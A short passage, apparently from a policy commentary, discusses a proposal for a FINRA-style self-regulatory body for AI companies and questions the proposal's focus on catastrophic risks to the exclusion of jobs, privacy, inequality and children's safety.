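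Thomas would limit the body to catastrophic risks and leave out job losses and copyright. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public won't trust an organization that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. The limit is odd for a body modelled on FINRA, which spends much of its time protecting ordinary customers from dishonest brokers. A statute could let the AI body protect ordinary users too, for instance by setting rules for how its members' chatbots treat children. But a body made up of the companies that Florida and eight other states are suing would need strong supervision to write good rules.
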